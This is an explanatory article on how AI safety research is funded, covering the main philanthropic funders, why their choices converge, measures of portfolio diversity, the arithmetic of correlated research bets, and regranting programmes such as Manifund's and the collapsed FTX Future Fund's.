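# Grantmaking mechanisms designed to diversify AI safety research

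## Who funds AI safety research and why their choices may coincide

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects on the world. This definition is close to the one in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of dozens of separate lines of work in the field. Philanthropists fund much of the research done outside AI companies, mostly through a few organizations. Some funders worry that projects chosen by so few people will rest on the same assumptions, and they have tried grantmaking methods that might spread money more widely.

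The catalogue includes very different lines of work. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks break a trained model into components and try to state what each one computes. Researchers who work on debate have AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. Researchers who work on guaranteed-safe AI aim to build systems whose outputs, such as computer code, come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.

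Nobody knows which of these will work, so a grant to any of them is a *research bet*, meaning money placed on a line of research that may fail. A funder holds many such bets, which together make up its *portfolio*, and the bets of all funders make up the field's portfolio. Bets are *correlated* when they tend to succeed or fail together, usually because they all depend on the same assumption, called a *shared premise*.

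Arb Research gives an example of a shared premise in its entry on High-Actuation Spaces, a small theoretical agenda. People working on it point out that much current alignment research assumes AI will keep running on its present substrate, linear algebra on graphics chips. If later systems run on something else, such as brain-like hardware, probes (tools that read a model's internal states) and steering (edits to those states) will not transfer. If a funder had made twenty grants for such methods, most could lose their value at once. A grant for work on debate would be more likely to stay useful, since debate operates on arguments rather than internal states.

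A hypothetical example shows how much a shared premise can lower the chance that at least one bet succeeds. Suppose a funder holds ten bets, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If the bets are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Now suppose all ten depend on the same premise, which has a 20 percent chance of being true, and each bet has a 50 percent chance of success if the premise is true. Each bet still has a 10 percent chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), just under 20 percent. If the funder splits the ten bets evenly between two unrelated premises with the same odds, that chance rises to about 35 percent without any extra spending.

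This arithmetic matters only to a funder who thinks the first success is worth much more than the second or third. A funder who sees safety research as a series of small, about equally useful improvements would care about the expected number of successes, which correlation doesn't change.

### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated November 1) lists the main philanthropic funders, with an estimate of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

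| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
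| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds modeled on SFF's | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for time-sensitive gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
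| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Public platform for proposals and donations | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | Early-stage grants to individuals and organizations | $1.2M | $4M |

The rows add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 percent to 54 percent, but this apparent diversification depends on some of the least certain figures in the table. Manifund calls many of the figures "best guesses." The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate that starts from a June 2026 statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants; by November, the foundation had not published a list of them. The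 $200 million for Longview comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

Some money also appears twice because it passes through more than one organization. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this does not change the overall picture, and that seems right for the totals.

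The overlap is more serious when counting independent sources of money. Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and he also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. Tallinn supplied the rest, and he and Moskovitz are both funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. So the effective number of funders, a measure of concentration, must be well below thirteen.

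It is also unclear how much of this is money for research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million in 2024 for technical alignment and oversight projects from the same funder. Those two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of fourteen. The categories differ too: training programs and security work count toward the larger total. (Transformer is a news outlet whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's catalogue as well, so even the descriptions of the field come partly out of the largest portfolio in it.)

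The table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, both of which are substantial. The UK government launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million, and the fund has since grown to more than £27 million. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. At the companies, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model by optimizing its outputs. Most of this work happens in the laboratories' post-training teams. Arb qualifies its estimate with "in some sense," and people could disagree about how much of the work is safety research and how much is product development.

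The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. Its public database lists only 20 grants in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee. BlueDot now makes far more grants to newcomers than the old fund did (1,276 when Manifund checked), but they average only about $7,000.

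### How the choices come to coincide

The number of funders does not determine how varied the funded research is, since a single large funder can hold a varied portfolio and a dozen small ones can all back the same three laboratories. Funders may agree on a project because it is good, so overlap is not in itself a mistake. It is a concern when the agreement has other causes, of which there are several.

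Few people decide which AI safety projects get funded. By Manifund's estimates, the thirteen funders together have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff for AI safety, including people in operations and communications, or around $13 million of expected 2026 giving per staff member. AISTOF has about one full-time-equivalent. Longview Philanthropy had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This could help unusual projects because fewer people can block them, but it also means that a typical grant depends on two people's judgment of what is promising.

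These staff also steer other people's money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions over 20 individual donors whom its partnerships team advises on AI safety, and Longview moves most of its money through recommendations to donors. A new donor who wants to add an independent judgment to the field but asks for expert advice first may get a list from the same few grantmakers. The list may differ from what Coefficient Giving funds itself. The organization says it can often point outside donors to opportunities that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, has chosen not to pursue.

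Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. Spreading funding this way makes grantees more independent, which is especially valuable in policy work. But it also tends to make funding across the field less diverse, because it rewards new donors for supporting grantees that the largest funder has already chosen.

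Someone with an unfamiliar idea also has few places to apply for funding. The post *Find funding fast*, which introduced a small public grant round called grantmaking.ai, includes the complaint that a few large funds distribute most AI safety money "privately." The bulletin supports this, since six of the thirteen funders take general applications and they account for only about 8 percent of the giving expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on particular subjects but finds most of its grants through its own research. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests.

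Funders and their advisers also know each other. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Michael Belinsky, who led that program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. For its first reviewers, grantmaking.ai recruited three people who already gave out money through Manifund. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which leads the Alignment Project, and now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Such links are normal in a small field, and no single one shows that one funder copied another, but together they mean that an opinion about a research agenda or a researcher can reach most funders quite quickly.

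Safety researchers also form a fairly closed network. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by keywords and examined who wrote with whom. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with other safety specialists. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

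The two fields are less separate than they look from those numbers, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both. The study also measures the gap between safety and ethics, so it cannot show whether safety researchers are divided among themselves. It is still relevant to a funder who relies on referees, because if most safety researchers work mainly with each other, a referee with expertise in safety will tend to share the field's habits.

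Applicants adapt to funders, which makes the problem harder to see. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend roughly $40 million on them (Open Philanthropy, 2025). *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes these areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with," and marks its favorite topics with a star and those that face a high bar with a dagger. It encourages applicants with more than one idea to avoid topics marked with a dagger and ideally choose a starred one.

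A funder that states which topics it prefers saves everyone time. But a researcher who has one idea on a preferred topic and another that is more unusual will submit the first, and the unusual idea never appears in anyone's statistics. The funder then receives many good proposals on its preferred topics and may reasonably conclude that those topics are where good work is being done.

Coefficient Giving says it also encourages its strongest grantees to come back with bigger plans. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Coefficient Giving's main constraint is staff time, and a large grant to a known team probably takes less staff time per dollar than twenty small grants to unfamiliar ones.

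A few AI companies employ a large share of the people with the relevant skills, who work on problems that the companies can use. When these people leave to start their own organizations, they take their methods and their sense of what is important with them. Coefficient Giving is looking for such founders through its Project Tailwind program. Company money also reaches funds that look independent. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all back the Alignment Project.

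The clearest recorded example of the harm this can cause comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. In October 2025, it wrote that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that others could correct their blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and said it was glad that AISTOF had been funding that area in the meantime. This is one funder's account, in a post asking for more donors, so it should not be given too much weight, but it describes the kind of lapse that a second, independent grantmaker can catch.

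### What the mechanisms change

Funders have tried several ways around these problems, and each changes a different part of grantmaking. Regranting changes who decides, because a donor gives individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to spend. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends this arrangement as fast, low-friction and proactive. Panels can change how they combine judgments. A champion rule lets one strongly favorable judge get a project funded whatever the others think, and SFF's S-process calculates an allocation from the value that several evaluators say they place on each extra dollar. Lotteries leave part of the decision to chance. A funder can draw lots among applications that have passed a quality screen (partial randomization), or donors can pool their money and draw lots for who directs all of it (a donor lottery). Prizes reward finished work rather than the plans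 that grants pay for. Fast grants use a short application and give a decision in days or weeks. Open calls let anyone who reads the published invitation apply, usually within a research agenda that the funder has written.

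## How to measure whether a portfolio is wide

A funder who wants a wider portfolio first has to decide what should vary. Grants can differ in their topics, the assumptions they depend on, the people and institutions doing the work, who selects them, and who funds them. These kinds of variety protect against different risks. For instance, having several donors helps a research group survive if one leaves, but it doesn't help if the group's central assumption is false.

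### Variety of one kind without another

The AI Safety Fund had many donors but only one manager at a time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two other American foundations as supporters. At first the Meridian Institute managed the whole fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, an association of AI developers, took over.

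Two people supplied the money for SFF's 2026 main round, but twelve part-time recommenders, working in three tracks, advised on where it should go. The round therefore looks very concentrated if you count donors but not if you count recommenders.

Funding more people also doesn't guarantee more topics. Separate research teams often make the same discovery at about the same time. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that this is unsurprising, because the open problems and many of the ways to attack them are public. A funder who replaces one established team with ten newcomers could end up with ten versions of the same project.

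Different topics can share a premise, as probes and steering do. Intellectually unrelated lines of research can also depend on the same institute, and all of them would stop if it ran out of money.

### The effective number of funders

A plain count of funders gives the same weight to one that spends $1 billion and one that spends $4 million. Ecologists have the same trouble with common and rare species. As *Diversity as effective numbers* (2012) explains, one solution is to ask how many equally abundant species would produce the diversity actually observed. For money, the usual version is

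effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is one funder's share of the total. The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl index, which US regulators use to judge market concentration. Four equal funders have an effective number of 4. If one of the four gives 85 percent of the money and the others 5 percent each, the effective number is about 1.4.

With dollar amounts, the same calculation divides the square of the total by the sum of the squared amounts. Manifund's bulletin gives the following results, in millions of dollars.

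- **2025:** 566.2² / (409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) = 320,582 / 173,368 = **1.85**
- **2026 (expected):** 1,852² / (1,000² + 250² + 200² + 100² + 100² + 64² + 45² + 40² + 20² + 11² + 10² + 8² + 4²) = 3,429,904 / 1,130,922 = **3.03**

In 2025 the money was about as concentrated as if it had come from slightly fewer than two equal funders. The expected figure for 2026 is three. This is a real increase if the estimates hold, but a few of them strongly affect the result.

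| Change to the bulletin's figures | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 2025, as given | 1.85 |
| Add $20M for Astralis, which has no 2025 figure | 1.98 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own $351M instead of $409M | 2.00 |
| 2026, as given | 3.03 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | 2.40 |
| Longview gives only what it gave in 2025 | 2.68 |
| Count Moskovitz's $29M in SFF's round with Coefficient Giving | 2.89 |
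| Only $700M of Coefficient Giving's $1B goes to AI | 3.88 |

The $20 million for Astralis and the $700 million for Coefficient Giving are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect. The bulletin's table lists $1 billion as Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety giving, but the bulletin's profile of the organization describes that sum as an allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider category. Because the largest share affects the formula's result most, an error in this figure matters more than an error in the smallest ones.

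Small omissions matter much less. The Future of Life Institute, which is missing from the bulletin's table, made $7 million in grants in 2025, and including it would only raise that year's figure to 1.90. Adding governments and the companies' own safety teams could change the figure a great deal, but there is no comparable data for them.

The formula also gives small funders very little weight, because it squares the shares. An alternative based on Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), gives them more weight and comes to 4.9 with the same 2026 figures. Both versions are valid, but someone worried about dependence on the largest donor should probably use the squared one. Someone who wants to know whether an applicant has other places to go might prefer the entropy version, or simply count the funders that accept applications. A funder shouldn't switch versions between years.

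### Counting how different the categories are

The effective number works for topics as well as funders, but for topics it depends on how finely they are divided. Suppose half of a portfolio's money goes to interpretability (research on what happens inside a model) and half to debate. The effective number of topics is 2. If someone divides interpretability into five subtopics with 10 percent of the money each, the effective number rises to 3.3, although no grant has changed.

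*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) separates diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the money is spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). In Stirling's example, twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. The effective number covers variety and balance but not disparity, because it treats any two categories as completely different.

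Rao-Stirling diversity adds disparity. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) gives it as

Δ = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two categories and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, here from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). It equals the average distance between two dollars picked at random from the portfolio. This version counts every pair twice, as i with j and as j with i. Stirling counts each pair once, so his figures are half as large, and a reader comparing two published values should check which version each one uses.

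Two example portfolios each split their funding evenly between two topics. The first funds probes and steering, which have an assumed distance of 0.2 because both depend on access to a model's internal states. The second funds probes and debate, which have an assumed distance of 0.8. Both portfolios have an effective number of 2, but their Rao-Stirling diversities are 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

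A value of 0.4 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it. *Patent Portfolio Analysis of Cities* (2016), which applies the measure to patents, also reports a transformed version on which 2.0 is twice as diverse as 1.0. The transformed value, 1 / (1 − Δ), is 1.11 for the first portfolio and 1.67 for the second. It equals the effective number when all distances between different categories are 1. The transformation also mostly removes the relabeling problem. If the five interpretability subtopics are at a distance of 0.1 from each other and 0.8 from debate, splitting interpretability into them raises the result only from 1.67 to 1.72.

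*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the formula has only two factors, one for disparity and one for the shares, so it cannot separate variety, balance and disparity. A low score might mean that there are few topics or that one of many topics has nearly all the money. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) compares the formula with an alternative that has separate terms for variety and balance, with the balance term based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A funder can easily fix the problem by publishing the number of topics, the largest share and the distances between topics alongside the score.

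It is harder to decide how to measure the distance between two lines of research. People who study scientific journals often calculate distances from citation patterns, but two lines of safety research could cite entirely different papers and still depend on the same premise. A funder worried about shared premises could instead list the main premises, mark which ones each line of research needs, and use the proportion on which two lines differ as the distance between them. These distances would be subjective. Stirling expects people with different views to arrive at different distances, and he suggests calculating diversity under each view to see whether the conclusion changes.

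### What a shared premise costs

Diversity scores describe how money is spread, but a funder usually cares about the chance that something works. Return to the ten bets with a 10 percent chance each, which give a 65 percent chance of at least one success if they are independent. Now suppose a shared premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each bet then has a 20 percent chance of success. If all ten bets need it, the chance of at least one success is

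0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45 percent.

With five bets on each of two independent premises, each group of five has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 33.6 percent chance of producing at least one success. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.336)², or 56 percent.

| Independent premises | Bets on each | Chance of at least one success | Equivalent number of independent bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% | 5.6 |
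| 2 | 5 | 56% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 63% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 10 |

The last column shows how many independent 10 percent bets would give the same chance. Adding the second premise provides more than half of the possible gain, and going from five to ten adds very little. A funder with one dominant premise should therefore look for one or two good alternatives before trying to cover everything.

A surprisingly small correlation is enough to cause this damage. Two bets on the same premise both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, compared with 0.01 if they were independent, which is a correlation of only 0.11. Funders could not detect that from the results of a few dozen grants, most of which fail, so they have to find shared premises by reading the proposals and working out what each one depends on.

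### Why breadth can pay

Dasgupta and Maskin assume, as in the ten-bet example, that when several teams work on one problem, society mainly benefits from the best result. In their model, two rival teams each choose a project from a line of possible projects. Projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and projects toward the ends are more unusual and cost more.

A team benefits only if it wins, but society benefits whichever team succeeds. If a team moves to a project less similar to its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed when the team fails. That is good for society but worth nothing to the team, so both teams choose projects that are too similar. The paper calls this conclusion tentative, and it models a race for profit or scientific priority, which describes some safety research better than the rest. Still, the result gives a funder a reason to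 pay extra for projects that differ from each other.

The number of independent decision makers may matter too. In the model in *The road not taken*, a merger between firms reduces both the variety of projects and duplicated research. If the same were true of grantmakers, merging two funds would avoid some duplicated work but lose some unusual projects. The comparison is only suggestive, because firms compete to sell products and funders don't.

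Mandler (2011) describes a related problem that builds up over time. Scientists who choose the project with the highest expected value may prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines of research that would eventually generate more value. A new line is riskier, and it can lead to more follow-up projects, whose value the first researcher doesn't take into account. In his model, less communication among scientists can help. That is worth considering before setting up another shared list of promising projects in a field where a few grantmakers and researchers all talk to each other.

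Returns also diminish within a topic. In the ten-bet example, the first bet on a premise adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a success, the fifth adds 4.1 and the tenth 1.3. Some duplication is still worth paying for, because a second team may succeed where the first failed. But if the tenth team succeeds, at least one of the other nine will probably have succeeded too.

The other argument for breadth is that early work produces information. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied when the US Air Force should develop several designs at once. He found the case for doing so clearest when the technical advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A grantmaker can do the equivalent by making small first grants, then larger follow-on grants to whichever lines of research look best.

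In the example, suppose a funder choosing between two independent premises can find out whether the first is true before committing any of the ten bets. If it is true, the funder places all ten on it, and if it is false, all ten go to the second. The chance of at least one success is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 67 percent, compared with 56 percent for an even split without the test. If the test uses up one of the ten grants, the chance is still 65 percent. Few premises in AI safety can be tested that cheaply or conclusively.

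Failed grants also provide information, though it is weaker. After five failures on one premise, the chance that the premise is true falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the next bet on it has about a 5 percent chance of success, compared with 10 percent for a bet on an untried premise. This only helps funders who hear about the failures, so grant reports that include them are valuable.

Sometimes exactly one of several competing premises is true. Dasgupta and Maskin mention that basic research sometimes has a single right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. Splitting ten bets evenly between two such premises gives a 67 percent chance of at least one success. If the funder knew in advance which premise was true and placed all ten bets on it, the chance would be 89 percent. In *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, Francetich (2014) studies a similar case, in which only one of two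 alternatives can succeed. Trying both at once costs more but can produce more data. However, results from either one are also evidence about the other, so a funder can learn something about both while paying for one.

### When breadth costs too much

The discussion so far has assumed that every premise is equally promising. In practice, diversity is rarely a "free lunch," as Stirling puts it. A funder has usually picked the projects it considers best first, so the ones that would widen the portfolio look worse.

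The example has a break-even point. Ten bets on the first premise give a 44.6 percent chance of at least one success. Suppose the funder moves five of them to a second premise, also 50 percent likely to be true, where each bet has a lower chance of success, s, if the premise holds. The five that stay have a 33.6 percent chance of producing a success, so the five that move must produce one with probability x, where

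1 − (1 − 0.336)(1 − x) = 0.446, which gives x = 16.6 percent.

Solving 0.5 × (1 − (1 − s)⁵) = 0.166 gives s = 7.7 percent, or an overall chance of 3.9 percent for each bet. Above that chance, the split does better than putting everything on one premise, so the funder can accept some projects that look less than half as promising as its usual ones. Below it, the split does worse.

Moving only one bet is easier to justify, because it gives up only the tenth bet on the first premise, which added 1.3 points. The move is worthwhile if the new bet has at least a 2.4 percent chance of success. If the original ten bets were independent, however, any replacement with less than a 10 percent chance of success would be a loss. Breadth makes up for lower quality only when it reduces correlation or the funder learns something from it.

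At the 3.9 percent break-even, the wider portfolio lowers the expected number of successes from 1.0 to about 0.7, so a funder who values every success about equally would still reject it.

Unfamiliar projects may also cost more, as Dasgupta and Maskin assume. In the example, one 10 percent bet on a new premise is worth making if it costs as much as three ordinary bets, but not if it costs as much as four. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, similarly finds that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials falls as the cost of each one rises. When research needs a large team or expensive equipment to make progress, a single well-funded project can be better than several small ones.

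None of these break-even figures is directly usable, because funders don't know whether an unusual project has a 2 percent or a 6 percent chance of success. Stirling's alternative is to state openly how much diversity is worth. Leaving out his term for interactions between projects, the value of a portfolio is

V = Σ pᵢ vᵢ + δΔ

where vᵢ is the funder's score for each line of research, Δ is the diversity of the portfolio and δ is the weight the funder puts on diversity. Suppose a familiar line scores 10, an unfamiliar one scores 4, and the distance between them is 1. With δ at 3 or less, the best portfolio puts everything on the familiar line. At 6, a quarter of the money goes to the unfamiliar one, and at 15 it gets 40 percent. A low δ makes sense for a funder who trusts its own scores, and a high one for a funder who suspects that the scores themselves rest on a shared premise.

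## Regranting: giving individuals their own budgets

A funder that suspects its own scores rest on a shared premise can use regranting, which lets individual regrantors make the funding decisions. The FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, tried regranting on a large scale in 2022. Manifund has run a smaller program for AI safety every year since 2023.

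### Running a program

The organizer first raises a pool of money. Manifund's first-round pool was about $2 million, including $1.5 million from one anonymous donor. Donors can give to the program as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new one. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 percent toward its own costs.

In 2026, Manifund also began to invite self-funded regrantors, who bring at least $50,000 of their own and decide how to spend it. Many good early grants go to individuals or to groups that are not yet registered charities, but the charitable accounts that wealthy donors often use mostly pay only registered charities. Manifund takes on the legal role and makes the payments. It also lets regrantors lend or invest, and repayments generally go back into the regrantor's account. For example, JueYan Zhang of AISTOF arranged a $400,000 loan to the research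 group Ink & Switch. Unlike regrantors who spend a delegated budget, self-funded regrantors are new donors as well as new judges of grants.

Next, the organizer chooses the regrantors, which Manifund considers the most important choice in the program. For 2025, it looked for people with good taste in projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and knowledge of places or subjects that other funders cover badly. It also preferred people without easy access to other grant money, since a professional grantmaker could often fund a good project anyway. In *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), the Future Fund similarly asked for people with good ideas that its own staff were likely to miss, and it expected to give no budget to many of the people it most admired.

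Budgets at the Future Fund ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. Manifund's first budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. For 2026, Manifund proposed giving 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start if it had $2 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million, presumably for later additions. Smaller budgets let an organizer try out more people, but a very small budget can't fund much. When commenters suggested in 2023 that inexperienced regrantors should start with $10,000, Manifund's Austin Chen replied that this pays for one or two months of someone's salary.

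The Future Fund paid its regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. This rewarded regrantors for finding good projects, but it also gave them a reason to pick projects the central staff would like, even though the program was meant to cover the staff's blind spots. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers, partly because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives.

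Each regrantor then decides alone, usually after talking with the recipient, so no committee can block an odd project or catch a bad one. Applicants can post proposals on Manifund's website, but regrantors can also approach people who haven't asked for money. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000. When necessary, Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

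Before paying, Manifund checks that the recipient is eligible and the grant is legal. It can veto any grant but says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor's judgment. The Future Fund reviewed grants mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours.

Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid because regrantors know the people they fund. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects, with more scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave $250,000 of his budget to a writing platform that CAIS was starting. Richardson's review of past grants for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, calls this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who value Hendrycks's own work can give to CAIS directly, and those who want his knowledge of other people's work get little from such a grant.

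The organizer can also have conflicts of interest. In 2023, Chen and Rachel Weinberg, a married couple who both worked on Manifund, each had a $50,000 budget. When commenters objected, Chen answered that the two needed to make grants themselves to build a good website for regrantors. He added that their main donor had known about the budgets in advance. Weinberg agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. She was later one of the first four backers of Timaeus, the grant Manifund is now proudest of.

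Manifund publishes each grant, its size, the people involved and the regrantor's reasons. Other funders can see who supports a new project and why, and anyone can judge the regrantors. Because of this openness, Manifund can't handle sensitive grants well and sends those applicants to other funders. The Future Fund published many grants but kept its list of regrantors private, which protected them from lobbying but made it harder for outsiders to hold them to account.

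Finally, the organizer gives more money to regrantors who do well. This is sensible but difficult in practice, because research can take years to show results and a program that runs yearly has to decide on top-ups much sooner. The organizer will probably have to go by how active regrantors have been and whether other people like their grants. Relying on other people's opinions may put regrantors who make unpopular bets at a disadvantage.

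### The Future Fund's trial and collapse

By mid-June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had given budgets to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them. The regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including 60 for AI worth $11 million. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the total. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few very active ones had used up their budgets and received more.

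The fund's staff said they would not have known about most of these opportunities without the regrantors, but they also estimated that about 80 percent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor's judgment much extra weight. If both are right, the program widened the search for projects much more than it widened the standards for judging them. That helps a funder that can't find enough good projects, but it helps less when the funder's own judgment rests on a shared premise, because then the 20 percent that staff would have doubted is the part that adds something different. These were early impressions from the people who ran the program, and the systematic review planned for October never had much chance to influence anything.

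On November 11, 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October with a promised grant of $158,000, which hadn't arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't find any and left the day after the deadline.

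Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money, because a US bankruptcy court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Some also felt uneasy about keeping money that might have come from fraud. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, set its grant aside and by 2024 had returned it to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. The US deadline for such claims has since passed, though *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* mentions a small remaining risk for people in other countries who received large grants.

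Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees in its own areas to apply for replacement funding. It applied the same standard as in its other programs, expected that standard to become stricter, and warned that many applications would fail. It recommended $753,162 in career transition grants for individuals and made separate grants to organizations. More than 100 people had been able to choose projects, but they all depended on one donor. After the collapse, the field's largest funder decided which projects it would rescue.

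Regranting protects grantees from the loss of a donor only if several donors fund the pool. An organizer can also reduce the risk to grantees by collecting the money before promising it, and by telling them not to quit a job or start a degree until the grant arrives.

### Where Manifund's regrantors give

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, listed 331 grants by July 2026, totaling $5.1 million from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The 2025 cycle (April 2025 to June 2026) accounts for 146 of these grants. They used $2.0 million of the cycle's $2.1 million budget, so little went unspent this time.

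The eight largest projects of the cycle took about 55 percent of the money.

| Project | What it is | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | Early-stage safety research group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Online forums and a conference venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | Program that brings new people into safety research | $115,000 | 4 |
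| *Seductive Machines and Human Agency* | Feature film about people gradually losing control to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research and interventions | Research on how AI systems should reason about agents they cannot affect directly | $80,000 | 3 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | Support for people who write about AI | $70,000 | 2 |

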